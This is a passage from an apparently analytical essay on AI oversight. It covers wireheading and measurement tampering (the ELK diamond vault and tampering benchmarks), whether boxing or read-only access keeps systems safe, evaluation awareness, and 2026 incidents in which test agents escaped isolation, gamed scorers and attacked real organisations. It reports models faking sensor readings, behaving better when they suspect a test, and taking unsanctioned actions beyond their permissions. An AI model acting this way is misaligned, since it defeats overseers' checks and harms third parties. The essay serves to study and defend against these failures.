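Here r̄ is the average reward the agent expects without the box, on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent that expects 0.9 without tampering may need to be 91% sure before it switches to tampering, while one that expects 0.5 needs to be only 67% sure. In this model, tampering becomes attractive at a lower level of certainty when the real task is hard.

A goal-seeking agent's goal is defined by what it observes, so it uses the box to show itself the goal already achieved if that takes fewer steps than achieving it. A prediction-seeking agent makes the box output something trivially predictable. Only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids relying on the box, because it gains by ruling out false theories about the world, and a box that returns its own program's output teaches it nothing. That doesn't help the utility much, because the agent seeks knowledge and the utility needs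 water in the tank.

Ring and Orseau also let the environment rewrite the agent's code. In the case they analyse, a reinforcement-learning agent that fully understands its environment then behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to preserve its code. The box already supplies the maximum reward, so the agent can lose reward only by losing that code. Their agents are too idealised to compute, so the result shows which behaviour some goals favour, not how likely a real model is to act that way.

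Hibbard's *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* proposes scoring the agent on the state of the world in its internal model instead of on its sensor readings. If the model represents the water and the gauge separately, the agent gains nothing by recalibrating the gauge. This requires an accurate model of the world, but Hibbard argues that an agent with an inaccurate one will fail in much simpler ways, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer. Large neural networks pose a harder problem, because nobody knows which of the numbers inside one represent the water.

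### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), explores this problem with a thought experiment. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and actuators. A trained model predicts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions. People judge the predicted videos, and the system carries out the sequence whose video looks best. Many sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so they have to rely on the video. A sequence that replaces the diamond with a fake, or tampers with the camera, can look just as good as one that stops a thief.

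The predictor must in some sense contain the missing information. It can correctly predict a video of a safe diamond after the camera has been disabled only if its calculations account for the tampering. Christiano and colleagues therefore ask how to train a second component, the reporter, to use those calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

People can provide correct answers only for cases simple enough for them to understand, and at least two different reporters would give those answers. One translates what the predictor has worked out into human terms, and the other works out what a person watching the video would believe. They disagree when a complicated plan fools the viewer, which is when the answer matters most. If people ever label a training case wrongly, training favours the second reporter, because it reproduces their mistakes.

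Christiano and colleagues hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022, either towards a solution or towards a clear understanding of why the problem is hard. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a follow-up from the Alignment Research Center, has the narrower aim of distinguishing cases where the model predicts that the diamond will really stay from cases where it predicts that someone will tamper with the cameras.

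### Testing tampering detectors

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, turned the thought experiment into tests. Each example describes a situation and includes several yes-or-no measurements of an outcome. In a trusted set of simple examples, the measurements always match the truth. In a wider untrusted set, an example's measurements are sometimes all positive even though the outcome did not happen. A detector has to separate these fake successes from real ones after being trained without the true answers for the untrusted set.

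In the vault version, each example is a short computer program. One part removes the diamond from a list but leaves a rock of the same hardness, and another rewrites the functions that report the vault's shine and contents. All three measurements then indicate that the diamond is still there, although it has been removed.

The researchers trained language models to predict the measurements, then looked for signs of the truth in the models' internal numbers. The second column of results compares the best detectors with simple baselines and a detector trained on the true answers, which serves as a ceiling.

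| Question | Measurement prediction (AUROC) | Detection of fake successes |
|---|---|---|
| Is the diamond still in the vault? | 0.97 | Four techniques did much better than the baselines |
| Did the AI in a story really make its profit target? | 0.92 | The best technique beat the baselines but fell far short of the ceiling |
| Does a text meet a stated condition? | 0.84 | The best technique beat the baselines but fell short of the ceiling |
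| Is a program correct, beyond passing its tests? | 0.77 | No technique clearly beat the simplest baselines |

Roger and colleagues are inconsistent about the vault result. In one place their techniques almost match the ceiling, and in another none comes close.

On the story and text questions, the best technique was to look for evidence of failed tampering. If a system falsifies the footage from only one of two cameras, the recordings conflict. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal numbers, to recognise cases with conflicting measurements. They then used it to flag cases where all the measurements agreed but the internal numbers resembled those in the conflicting cases.

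This fits the pattern of results, because conflicting measurements are strong evidence of tampering only in the vault and story datasets. In the other two, measurements can disagree without tampering, as when a wrong program passes some tests and fails others. But the models also predicted the measurements less accurately in those two datasets, so it isn't clear which difference made detection harder.

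The tests are also easier than real use because Roger and colleagues wrote or generated the tampering themselves, and no system was being trained against the detectors. A system that loses reward whenever a detector flags it might learn to stop tampering, or to tamper in ways the detector misses.

### Whether more sensors would help

An obvious response is to add more sensors. The utility could install a second level gauge, a camera above the water and a flow meter on the outlet. The argument that this doesn't solve the problem has four premises:

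1. The system chooses actions for their effect on the readings, or on people's judgement of the readings.
2. For any set of sensors, some states of the world produce the readings of a success without the success.
3. The system is able to find such a state and bring it about.
4. Doing so costs the system less than real success would.

If all four premises are true, the system tampers, and people see only good readings. Adding sensors doesn't make the first premise false, because the new readings become part of the target. The extra sensors rule out some false successes, but probably never all of them. They also make tampering harder and require more resources for it, which could make the third or fourth premise false for a particular system, but both might be true again for a more capable one.

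Christiano and colleagues favour having many independent sensors, including cameras that watch each other, but argue against relying on them. The approach may fail against a sufficiently sophisticated system, and at best, whether it works depends on the circumstances. They also consider it dangerous and unstable to need more and more sensors to protect the diamond from the system guarding it.

The reply is that sensors don't have to be impossible to fool if each one makes tampering riskier. Suppose successful tampering saves the system 10, and a conflict between the readings leads to a penalty of 100. If the system can falsify each sensor with probability p, independently of the others, then tampering with all n of them pays only if:

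$10\,p^n > 100\,(1 - p^n)$

If the system has a 90% chance of fooling each sensor, one sensor is enough to deter tampering. At 99%, the utility needs ten sensors, and at 99.9% it needs 96. Each tenfold reduction in the system's failure rate therefore requires about ten times as many sensors, which is the race Christiano and colleagues want to avoid. A larger penalty can replace many of the sensors. With a penalty of 1,000, one sensor is enough at 99%.

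The calculation assumes the readings are independent, which they wouldn't be if the gauges shared a server or network. The same limit applies when redundant gauges are used to guard against an outside attacker. A check outside the system's reach is safer, such as an engineer measuring the tank with a rod on days the model can't predict. But if the utility uses her results to train the model, they become another reading for it to optimise, and it could learn to influence what she finds or writes down.

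The penalty also has to come in time. A 10% chance of being caught can make tampering a losing strategy over thousands of routine pumping decisions, but it offers little protection against a single action that does irreversible damage. For such actions, Roger and colleagues suggest having a model predict the measurements and checking the prediction for tampering before anyone carries out the plan. They warn that this adds little if the checks fail on exactly the dangerous plans.

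Independent sensors are therefore most useful when the outcome is concrete and shows up quickly. Roger and colleagues give the example of an AI system running a power plant. It could resell purchased electricity instead of generating any, or hack the meters, but engineers can measure fuel use, heat and output in separate ways within hours. Many of the utility's tasks have similarly concrete outcomes, such as whether a tank holds water.

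They also describe how even perfect tampering detection would fail for research whose value people can't judge until it is finished. An AI system could avoid doing useful work without falsifying anything, because no short-term measurement would show the difference. Pipe maintenance poses a milder version of this problem for the utility. If the model keeps postponing repairs, every gauge can read correctly for years while the pipe walls get thinner.

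## Whether a system is safer offline or with read-only access

The simplest protection against tampering is to give a system fewer connections, because a model can't recalibrate a gauge it can't reach. The extreme case is isolation, called boxing in older texts, which means running the system without a connection to outside networks. Isolation also cuts off the live feed, so the utility would lose everything the feed adds to its decisions.

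### The argument for isolation

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A system can cause harm outside its own computers only through a channel, meaning a route by which what happens inside affects what happens outside.
2. Isolation closes the channels.
3. An isolated system is therefore safe.

The first premise is hard to dispute, but the second is harder to defend once anyone wants to use the system. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accept that people could stop an AI from affecting the world by burying its computers in a dozen metres of concrete and letting nobody near them. But they argue that the result would be "safe, but useless", because nobody could use it to cure cancer or invent anything. To be useful, a system needs some channel through which its work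 reaches people.

Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of an AI that is allowed to talk to only one person, Alice, in the hope that it will produce remarkable new technology through her. Since nobody could have built this technology without the AI, Alice will have to do many things she doesn't fully understand. They conclude that Alice then serves as the AI's arms and legs.

The Alice argument doesn't depend on persuasion, though people often read it that way. Alice could resist all persuasion and still carry out a harmful plan that she can't understand. Yudkowsky also thinks a sufficiently smart AI could talk its way past a guard, and he reports winning a $20 bet by playing the AI in a private chat and convincing the other person to let him out. One conversation with $20 at stake is weak evidence about trained guards.

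The strength of the argument depends on whether Alice can check what she receives. If an isolated model suggests that someone left valve 14 closed, the town's duty engineer can go and look. If it designs a new chemical to replace chlorine, she would need years of trials to test it and might still miss a slow effect. Finding an answer is often much harder than checking it, and in those cases an isolated system can be useful without anyone acting on unchecked answers. Some AI safety research may be like this, since much of it consists of text and code. Yudkowsky and Soares, however, are thinking of inventions beyond human ability, which they compare to a machine built by aliens with a strong incentive to trick people.

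The engineer can also limit how much information the model's output can carry. If she draws up and checks 16 valve plans and lets the model only choose between them, its answer carries four bits. A free-form plan of 2,000 tokens, each from a vocabulary of 100,000, could carry up to about 33,000 bits. With the fixed list, the model can still choose the wrong plan for the night, but only from plans she has checked. The list also excludes good plans she hadn't thought of, and finding those may be why the utility wanted a general model.

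So the second premise is false for any system that people use, though some open channels are much riskier than others. Yudkowsky and Soares say that restricting a system stops keeping people safe once they let it affect the world in order to use it. That seems right when the system produces superhuman inventions, but too strong when it gives answers that people can check.

### WebGPT's ten commands

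Read-only access looks like a sensible compromise between isolation and full control. In 2021, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI tried a version of this on the web in *WebGPT*, fine-tuning GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-only browser. At each step, software showed the model the question, part of the current page and the passages it had already quoted. The model replied with one of ten commands, such as searching, following a link, scrolling or quoting a passage. After at most 100 actions, it wrote an answer from its quotations.

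People preferred the best version's answers to those written by the human demonstrators of the browser 56% of the time, and to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. These figures don't isolate the benefit of web access, because the model also learned from about 6,000 human demonstrations and a large set of human ratings.

Only two of the ten commands reached the outside world. One sent a search query to Microsoft's Bing, and the other followed a link to fetch an existing page. The model had no command for filling in a form. Human raters judged its answers partly by their references, and Nakano and colleagues explain that with access to forms, the model could have edited Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source for itself. Such an edit would be measurement tampering, as in the tank gauge example. If the model had ever made one by chance, reinforcement learning, which strengthens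 whatever earns a high score, would probably have reinforced the behavior.

Nakano and colleagues judged the risk from real-world side effects to be very low because the permitted commands could do little and GPT-3 seemed far too weak to gain more access. They accepted that a capable enough system could gain more access, but there was little evidence to go on, and they cited a science fiction novel, Max Harms's *Crystal Society*. They proposed that the more capable a model is, the stronger the proof of safety should be before anyone connects it to the web, even for training. They also suggested tripwire tests to catch exploitative behaviour early. A tripwire is generally a planted opportunity to misbehave that raises an alarm when a system takes it.

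OpenAI wrote in its public announcement that following existing links "can have side-effects". It considered the model far from capable enough to exploit these dangerously, but said that the risks increase with capability and that it was working on internal safeguards.

The reassurance therefore depended on both a restricted browser and a weak model, and only the browser would stay the same as models improved. The models in the 2026 incidents, covered in the next section, were far more capable than GPT-3.

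WebGPT's method also multiplied its requests. The best version attempted each question 64 times, browsing separately each time, and a second model picked the best answer. Discarding the other 63 answers didn't undo the searches and page visits made to produce them.

### Why a request also sends something out

Reading a web page reveals information about the reader, because the reader's computer must first send a request to the computer that stores the page. The request shows which page someone wants, when, and from which network address. A search also reveals the words of the query. If the utility's model searches for the symptoms of a failed chlorine pump, the search company has a record suggesting that the utility may have a chlorine problem.

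The request can also change something on the site that receives it. It usually adds a line to a log, and it may raise a page's view count, which affects what the site recommends to other people. Some links trigger an action when opened, such as confirming an appointment or cancelling a subscription.

Web standards distinguish requests that retrieve pages, which should change nothing important, from requests that submit changes. But each website's programmers decide what a request does on their site, and many ignore the distinction. Browsers that loaded links in advance to save time sometimes logged people out or deleted their files, because the sites had put those functions behind ordinary links.

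Reading data from industrial devices can also have side effects. Some devices clear an alarm or reset a counter when software reads it, so if two programs check the same alarm, the second may not detect it. Frequent requests can also overload an old controller or drain a sensor's battery.

Read-only access therefore limits the requests a system is permitted to make, but the system is still connected to the network, and its requests may still have effects. Read-only access also doesn't block hidden instructions. A model that can read both the repair log and the web might include private details from the log in a search query, either by mistake or because someone planted an instruction to do so.

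### Stored copies and one-way links

A developer can avoid these requests by downloading the material first. The model then searches a stored copy on a nearby computer, so no outside website receives its queries or changes because of them.

But the copy goes out of date. If a fact has a 0.1% chance of changing on any given day, the copy has a 3% chance of being out of date on it after a month and 31% after a year. Most of WebGPT's questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, such as why society considers certain words bad. A month-old copy would probably have worked almost as well as the live web for these, although OpenAI would have needed its own search engine for it. A tank reading can go out of date much faster. If the tank loses 10 cubic metres an hour, a day-old figure is wrong by 240 cubic metres.

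Engineers can send such readings over a physically one-way link, also called a data diode. In a common design, an optical fibre has a light source only at the sending end and a light detector only at the receiving end. Unlike a read-only account, which restricts writing through software, the link has no hardware for sending data back, so no software error or planted instruction can make it do so.

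One-way links are less convenient than ordinary connections. The sender gets no confirmation that a reading arrived, so it has to send each reading more than once. If 1% of transmissions fail independently, sending each reading three times reduces the loss to one in a million. The model also can't request a particular gauge's reading, so the link has to carry readings from every gauge. Ordinary software on the model's side can store them all for the model to query locally.

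| Arrangement | Age of the newest data | What leaves the model's computers |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation without a feed | Whatever people type in | Answers |
| Stored copy | Days to months | Answers |
| One-way link | Seconds | Answers |
| Read-only requests | Seconds | Answers and requests |
| Read and write access | Seconds | Answers, requests and commands |

The first three arrangements have the same outgoing channel. The isolation argument is about harm that leaves the system, so it gives the utility no direct reason to prefer an adviser with no data to one that receives live data over a one-way link. The link does expose the model to false readings and planted text, since it doesn't filter what it carries. If the model also has an ordinary internet connection, the link protects only the plant.

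### The dispute over WebGPT

WebGPT started an argument among AI safety researchers about whether to connect models to the internet at all. Jacob Hilton, one of its leaders, defended the project in a post on the forum LessWrong, *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI* (Hilton, 2022). He considered the worry that such research would encourage others to let models act in the outside world. He called the worry worth taking seriously but thought the case for it was weak.

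He argued mainly that more capable models need less access to cause harm. Restrictions would therefore have to be severe to make much difference, and such restrictions would hinder research to a degree he found hard to justify. He added that connecting weak models reveals problems while the stakes are low and gives institutions practice in handling them.

Critics on the forum agreed that GPT-3 was not dangerous but objected to the direction of the research. They saw WebGPT as roughly reinforcement learning on the internet, which would reward a system for pursuing goals in a setting where its actions have permanent side effects and people struggle to supervise it. They also expected others to copy the approach. But Nakano and colleagues used reinforcement learning with live access for only some versions, and their best model learned by imitating people and then chose among its 64 attempts.

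The critics also thought Hilton drew the wrong conclusion from his own premise. If a capable model can do great harm with very little access, that sounds like a reason to restrict access severely. Even mild restrictions might help for a while by making it harder for a model to learn how the world works and how to manipulate people.

Others defended WebGPT by arguing that a weaker model with more access is preferable to a stronger model with less. The two might be equally useful, but on this view most of the danger comes from models that pursue goals in ways people don't understand, and that danger grows with capability. Developers are in an unstable position if their powerful model is safe only while isolated, because a single leak could be catastrophic.

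A deliberately crude formula helps to show what the two sides disagree about. Let c be a model's capability, a its access to the outside world, and R the risk:

$R = c^k a$

The exponent k measures how much more strongly risk depends on capability than on access. If k is 1, a tenfold increase in capability requires a tenfold cut in access to keep risk constant. If k is 3, it requires a thousandfold cut, which is Hilton's point about severe restrictions. Halving access lets developers double capability at the same risk if k is 1, but increase it by only 26% if k is 3. The lower k is, the longer a partial restriction can offset the risk from growing capability.

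The same exponent decides the bargain. If usefulness is capability times access, U = ca, then:

$R = U c^{k-1}$

If k is 3, a model with twice the capability carries four times the risk for the same usefulness, so the weaker model with more access is safer. If k is below 1, the stronger, more isolated model is safer. Both defences of WebGPT therefore depend on k being well above 1. Nobody has measured k, and it could easily differ between tasks such as operating valves and writing emails.

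One objection is that a model can be capable in some areas and not in others. A developer might want a model that is expert in pipe corrosion but ignorant of computer security and politics, and withholding information is one way to get it. The bargain also requires someone to accept a weaker model, but in practice companies have built models far more capable than GPT-3 and far better connected than WebGPT.

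Hilton considered whether isolation might matter more during a period when models can do serious damage but can't yet escape from a restricted environment. Setting a precedent for open access could make that period more dangerous. He wasn't persuaded, but the argument seems to deserve more weight than he gave it, because the restrictions would hold during that period and prevent real damage. He did think people should consider carefully before training models on tasks that require real-world side effects. Assistants such as Muse now carry out such tasks for their users.

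Keeping a system offline is more useful during training than after it. During training, isolation protects against a model whose behaviour nobody has tested yet, and it prevents side effects in the outside world from earning a reward. Cutting the connection later doesn't remove what the model has already learned. WebGPT had internet access both in training and in use, although Yudkowsky and Soares write that developers don't give AIs access during training.

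### Whether developers would use isolation

Isolation could work technically and still not be reliable protection, because developers may not use it. The technical case for it is stronger than the Alice argument implies. Developers can combine many independent barriers, and even a superintelligent system would not be omniscient, so it couldn't easily plan around barriers if it didn't know what they were. If each of five barriers independently stops 90% of attempts, only one attempt in 100,000 gets past them all.

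But as with the town's pressure gauges, a shared cause can make all the barriers fail at once, and the most likely one here is that someone decides to connect the system. Two examples show how this can happen without a system breaking out. In early 2023, Microsoft added a GPT-4-based chatbot with live web access to Bing, and free software already let anyone who could run an open model connect it to tools.

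Yudkowsky and Soares think there are strong commercial reasons to give AI systems internet access. An AI that can read a customer's email and browse the web earns more than one that can't, and a company that holds back may lose to a less careful rival. They also point out that so many connections produce far more interactions than people can monitor. The limits that developers do set often fail. Yudkowsky and Soares cite 2024 research that found 20 vulnerabilities in 11 software frameworks built around language models.

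These are reasons to expect little isolation by default, but they don't show that isolation is impossible. A water utility doesn't compete to sell AI assistants, and it can keep its control network off the internet whatever Microsoft does. But the companies that decide whether to isolate the most capable models do compete with one another.

### Counting an offline system as dangerous

If developers will probably connect a system to the outside world eventually, it makes sense to judge it as though they already had. In *Where are the red lines for AI?*, von Wendt (2022) lists seven properties that could make an AI dangerous, including broad capabilities, opaqueness and computing power. He deliberately leaves out its connection to the outside world because someone could connect a dangerous system, by accident or on purpose, without changing the system itself. He compares such a system to dynamite,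 which people treat as dangerous even when no match is nearby. He considers restricting access an inherently insecure way to contain a dangerous system.

The chance that someone will have connected an isolated system grows over time. If the chance is 10% each year, it reaches 65% over ten years. By then, a safety assessment that assumes isolation would probably be out of date.

A commenter on von Wendt's essay objected that dynamite is a poor comparison because it has its full explosive power when it leaves the factory, while a learning system may become dangerous through long contact with the world. On this view, engineers who connect more sensors and actuators during training help create the danger. Von Wendt answered that he had not meant dynamite as a model of AI, only that if a system would be dangerous with access, people should also consider it dangerous without access.

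The two positions are compatible if we distinguish training from use. Connecting a model with fixed weights to the internet doesn't change the model, so von Wendt is right about that case. If a model is still in training, the connection affects what its weights become. Von Wendt's list also gives connections an indirect role, because it includes how much an AI knows about the world, and a live feed adds to that knowledge.

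By 2026, the discussion had moved from hypothetical systems to products. *Smokey, This Is Not 'Nam* (2026), a follow-up to von Wendt's essay, argues that many people already run agents with very broad permissions on weak infrastructure, citing Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, as one example. It adds that deployment happens in small steps, so there may never be an obvious moment to raise the alarm. This is a problem for any rule that draws a single line between offline and online systems.

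### What the utility should disconnect

A weaker version of the argument for isolation still holds, because removing a connection prevents the harms that depend on it, for as long as it stays removed. This doesn't make a system safe, but it lets people assess each connection separately and keep only those worth their risk. This resembles the security principle of least privilege, which official guidance applies to AI agents.

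The earlier burst sensor example shows how the comparison could work. The utility's best policy costs 10 a night without readings and 1.68 with the sensor and an immediate response. Suppose the utility puts its model behind a one-way link, and the duty engineer closes the valve by hand 15 minutes after an alarm. If the damage builds up evenly over ten hours, the delay adds about 0.48 a night. The total is then 2.16, so the utility keeps 94% of the sensor's value without giving the model control of the valve.

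Write access would save the remaining 0.48, plus a little of the engineer's time. If operating a valve wrongly could cause damage of 1,000,000, for instance by letting contaminated water into the supply, write access would be worthwhile only if it added fewer than about one such accident every 5,800 years. A few months of testing the model could not show that accidents would be that rare.

Going fully offline would also be a mistake. It would cost the utility 7.84 a night more than the one-way link, and the engineer would still be acting on the model's advice. It would mainly protect against false readings and planted instructions, but the utility can get much of that protection more cheaply by sending only numbers over the link and checking them against other gauges.

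A process that can't wait 15 minutes, such as the conveyor belt, needs some device with write access. The device can be a simple controller with fixed limits, while the general model stays behind the one-way link and advises the people who set those limits.

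## Testing a system with and without live data

The utility would want to test a model before giving it control of the town's valves. A test on recorded or simulated data puts nobody at risk but may not show how the model behaves with live data, while a more realistic test on live systems can harm people who never agreed to take part. AI developers face the same choice when they decide whether to test models with internet access. In 2026, several of them discovered that models they were testing had broken into other organisations' computers.

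### What recorded data leave out

The easiest test is to replay old readings. The utility could give the model last winter's pressures, ask what it would do at each point, and compare its answers with what the engineers did. But the model's actions don't change the recording. If the model reopens valve 14 at two in the morning, and that night's crew reopened it at six, the recorded pressure stays low for another four hours. The model might reasonably infer that the valve is stuck and try something more drastic, which it wouldn't have needed to do in reality.

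A simulator does respond, because it calculates how the pressure would change after each command. However, it contains only the events its builders thought of. If they left out residents who phone in false complaints, the test does not measure how the model handles them.

The utility could also run the model in shadow mode, where the model receives the live feed and software records its commands without carrying them out. This tests the model on real readings without putting anyone at risk, but the model's commands still don't affect those readings. Shadow mode is also slower than a simulator, which can produce thousands of bursts overnight. A main that bursts on 2% of nights provides about seven bursts a year, and a model that handled all seven correctly could still have an error rate as high as 35% at the 95% confidence level.

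### Whether a model can tell that it is in a test

General models are also harder to test because they may behave differently when something in the context suggests a test. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. A live feed contains many signs that the situation is real, such as today's date, news that matches it, pages that change between visits and replies from strangers. A test on stored data lacks these signs unless the testers fake them.

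Removing the live feed to make a test safe can reveal to the model that it is being tested. Suppose half of a model's sessions are tests, and a live feed works in 90% of real sessions but only 10% of tests. A model that used this evidence correctly would estimate a 10% chance of being in a test when it had a working feed and a 90% chance when it didn't.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported how often a model's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test. The rate rose from 2% to 20.6% over one experimental OpenAI training run. They also found evidence that this belief affects behaviour. Models took fewer covert actions when they thought someone was evaluating them than when they didn't.

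*What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026) gives a later figure for Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic released to a limited group of security partners in April 2026. The model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests. This figure isn't comparable with the earlier one, because the models, tests and counting methods all differ. It is also an average, and awareness was highest in the scenarios that matter most for safety, such as those about resisting shutdown or working with little supervision.

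To see how much this could distort a test, suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction m of cases when it suspects nothing, and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in a share s of the test cases, the tester measures:

$m_{\text{test}} = (1 - s)\,m$

When s is 29%, the measured rate is 71% of the true rate, which is a tolerable error. If s reaches 90% in the most important scenarios, the measured rate is only a tenth of the true rate. These assumptions are extreme, since a model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it or acting on it.

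The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, concludes that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Based on the case of Mythos Preview, Verma and Tkeshelashvili think tests before release remain necessary but can't be the main means of control. Anthropic added a 24-hour review before letting its staff use the model widely as an agent, but the most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, in monitored internal use.

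A model can also make the opposite mistake and take real data for a test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model, was on the real internet during one exercise but reasoned that the 2026 date proved its surroundings were staged. A model with an earlier knowledge cutoff can mistake a correct date for an invented one. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that in a different exercise, the same model concluded that it probably was 2026 and that GitHub, a site where programmers share code, was "genuinely real". It still treated the developers it met there as part of the exercise.

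In a test of good behaviour, a model that suspects it is being tested can look safer than it is. In a hacking exercise with a real internet connection, the same suspicion can make the model more dangerous, because it treats real targets as simulated.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Before releasing a model, developers test its hacking ability to learn what it could help an attacker do. In a typical exercise, called capture the flag, the model has to break into a practice computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Developers often switch off safeguards for these tests because they learn little about a model's abilities if it refuses to attack.

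In July 2026, OpenAI was running such tests on agents it meant to isolate from the internet and from one another. The agents got around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained limited private data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, carried out for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack.

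Impossible tasks seem to have contributed a great deal to the incident. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident.

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring software worked so that they could fool it. This is measurement tampering, with a test score in place of the tank gauge. A month earlier, in July, Fortune (2026) had described the agents as looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets, and a Hugging Face employee had said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The attack gained most of the agents nothing, because they already had an answer that OpenAI's scorer would have accepted.

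OpenAI ran these agents without the instructions, automatic reviews and classifiers that it uses in its public products, and without the software that monitors models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. In tests after the incident, the usual ChatGPT setup reduced the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

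### Anthropic's three organisations

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. It found six in which Claude models had reached the internet and gained access to real systems, belonging to three organisations in all. The earliest was in April. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that provided the test environment, had left a connection open.

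In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had noticed anything. The models still had their safety training, but the classifiers and monitoring used with Anthropic's public models were off.

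The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised a real company and carried on. Mythos 5 noted early in its run that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. An unreleased research model, the newest of the three, worked out that its target was real and stopped, though later than Anthropic would have liked. Anthropic sees possible improvement from older to newer models but warns that three uncontrolled incidents can't establish this.

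### The AI Security Institute's 122 runs

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave its agents internet access and had the developers' hacking classifiers switched off so that it could measure what a capable attacker could do. Between 25 and 28 July, agents on one of its exercises took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. The institute's *Incident Report* (2026) gives enough detail to break these actions down by model.

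| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. A human reviewer refused the code. SC Media reports that an outsider named Demir, who had challenged the code, told Reuters he hadn't realised he was arguing with AI agents and had begun to doubt his own conclusion. The institute found no resulting harm, but it says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because people were alert.

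The institute's security team stopped all the runs within an hour of an alert about unusual traffic. The alert came from general security monitoring because nobody had set up software to watch this test as it ran.

Live tests also make it harder to get independent results, because each run can change the conditions for the next. One agent left messages and account details on GitHub, and agents in later runs found and used them, so the nine Mythos 5 runs can't be counted as nine independent pieces of evidence. With a simulator, a tester can reset the conditions between runs.

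### Medicare and other cases

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics, which holds aggregate figures on health spending and drug subsidies. The Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced this on 24 September and said OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it. The government said the agent had not accessed any personal information. OpenAI said its models "took actions we did not intend".

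Some incidents began with tasks unrelated to hacking. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site, claiming it might have information about an unsolved murder. The site marked the tip as spam, so it never reached the police. WebGPT could not have filled in the form with its ten commands.

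By mid-October, OpenAI's public list contained 19 incidents, according to Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* (2026). Most had happened in May or June, but OpenAI found or published them months later. In one, a model asked to find public information got into an organisation's internal system, changed it and downloaded 147,451 rows of non-public data without telling the evaluators. In another, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet and spent money from it without permission.

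### Why the counts are not rates for ordinary use

Anthropic found six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, while the AI Security Institute found ten in 122, or about one in 12. The institute's rate is nearly 2,000 times Anthropic's, and much of the difference is probably due to which runs each organisation counted. Anthropic included every run in which Claude could have obtained internet access, though many of those environments may have had no open connection. The institute gave every agent a connection and a task that was hard to complete.

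Neither rate measures how often the utility's assistant would attack someone while booking a crew's travel. The agents in these tests had instructions to break into something, and the developers' classifiers were off. Some of the institute's agents also had faulty instructions, which led them to treat the task as having no permitted solution. The institute says that the configurations it tested are not on sale, and that it has seen no clear sign of similar activity outside tests.

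The lack of reports from ordinary use is only weak reassurance, though. The organisations that Claude broke into hadn't noticed, and OpenAI discovered several of its own incidents months afterwards. Even a rate of one incident per million tasks would mean ten incidents a day for a service that handled ten million tasks a day.

The number of companies involved can also be misleading. Models from Anthropic, Google and Meta all reached real systems during tests by Irregular. An OpenAI model did too, breaking into a real website that shared its name with a fictional company in the exercise, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). These cases have a shared cause, so they are weaker evidence about security across the industry than four separate failures would be. They do show that several developers' models will attack a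 real target in these conditions.

### Careless security or early loss of control

Some observers attribute the incidents to negligent security and think the agents did roughly what their testers had asked. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found it "entirely unsurprising" that the institute's agents attacked real targets, given an open connection and disabled classifiers. Associated Press reports that industry critics blame security lapses at the companies. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using unauthorised messages and internet access, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July didn't grasp what this meant.

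Anthropic takes a similar view of its own three incidents, which it considers closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's values. It saw no evidence that Claude was pursuing a goal of its own. This conclusion is fairly convenient for Anthropic, which sells the model, because a misconfigured connection is easier to fix than a model's disposition.

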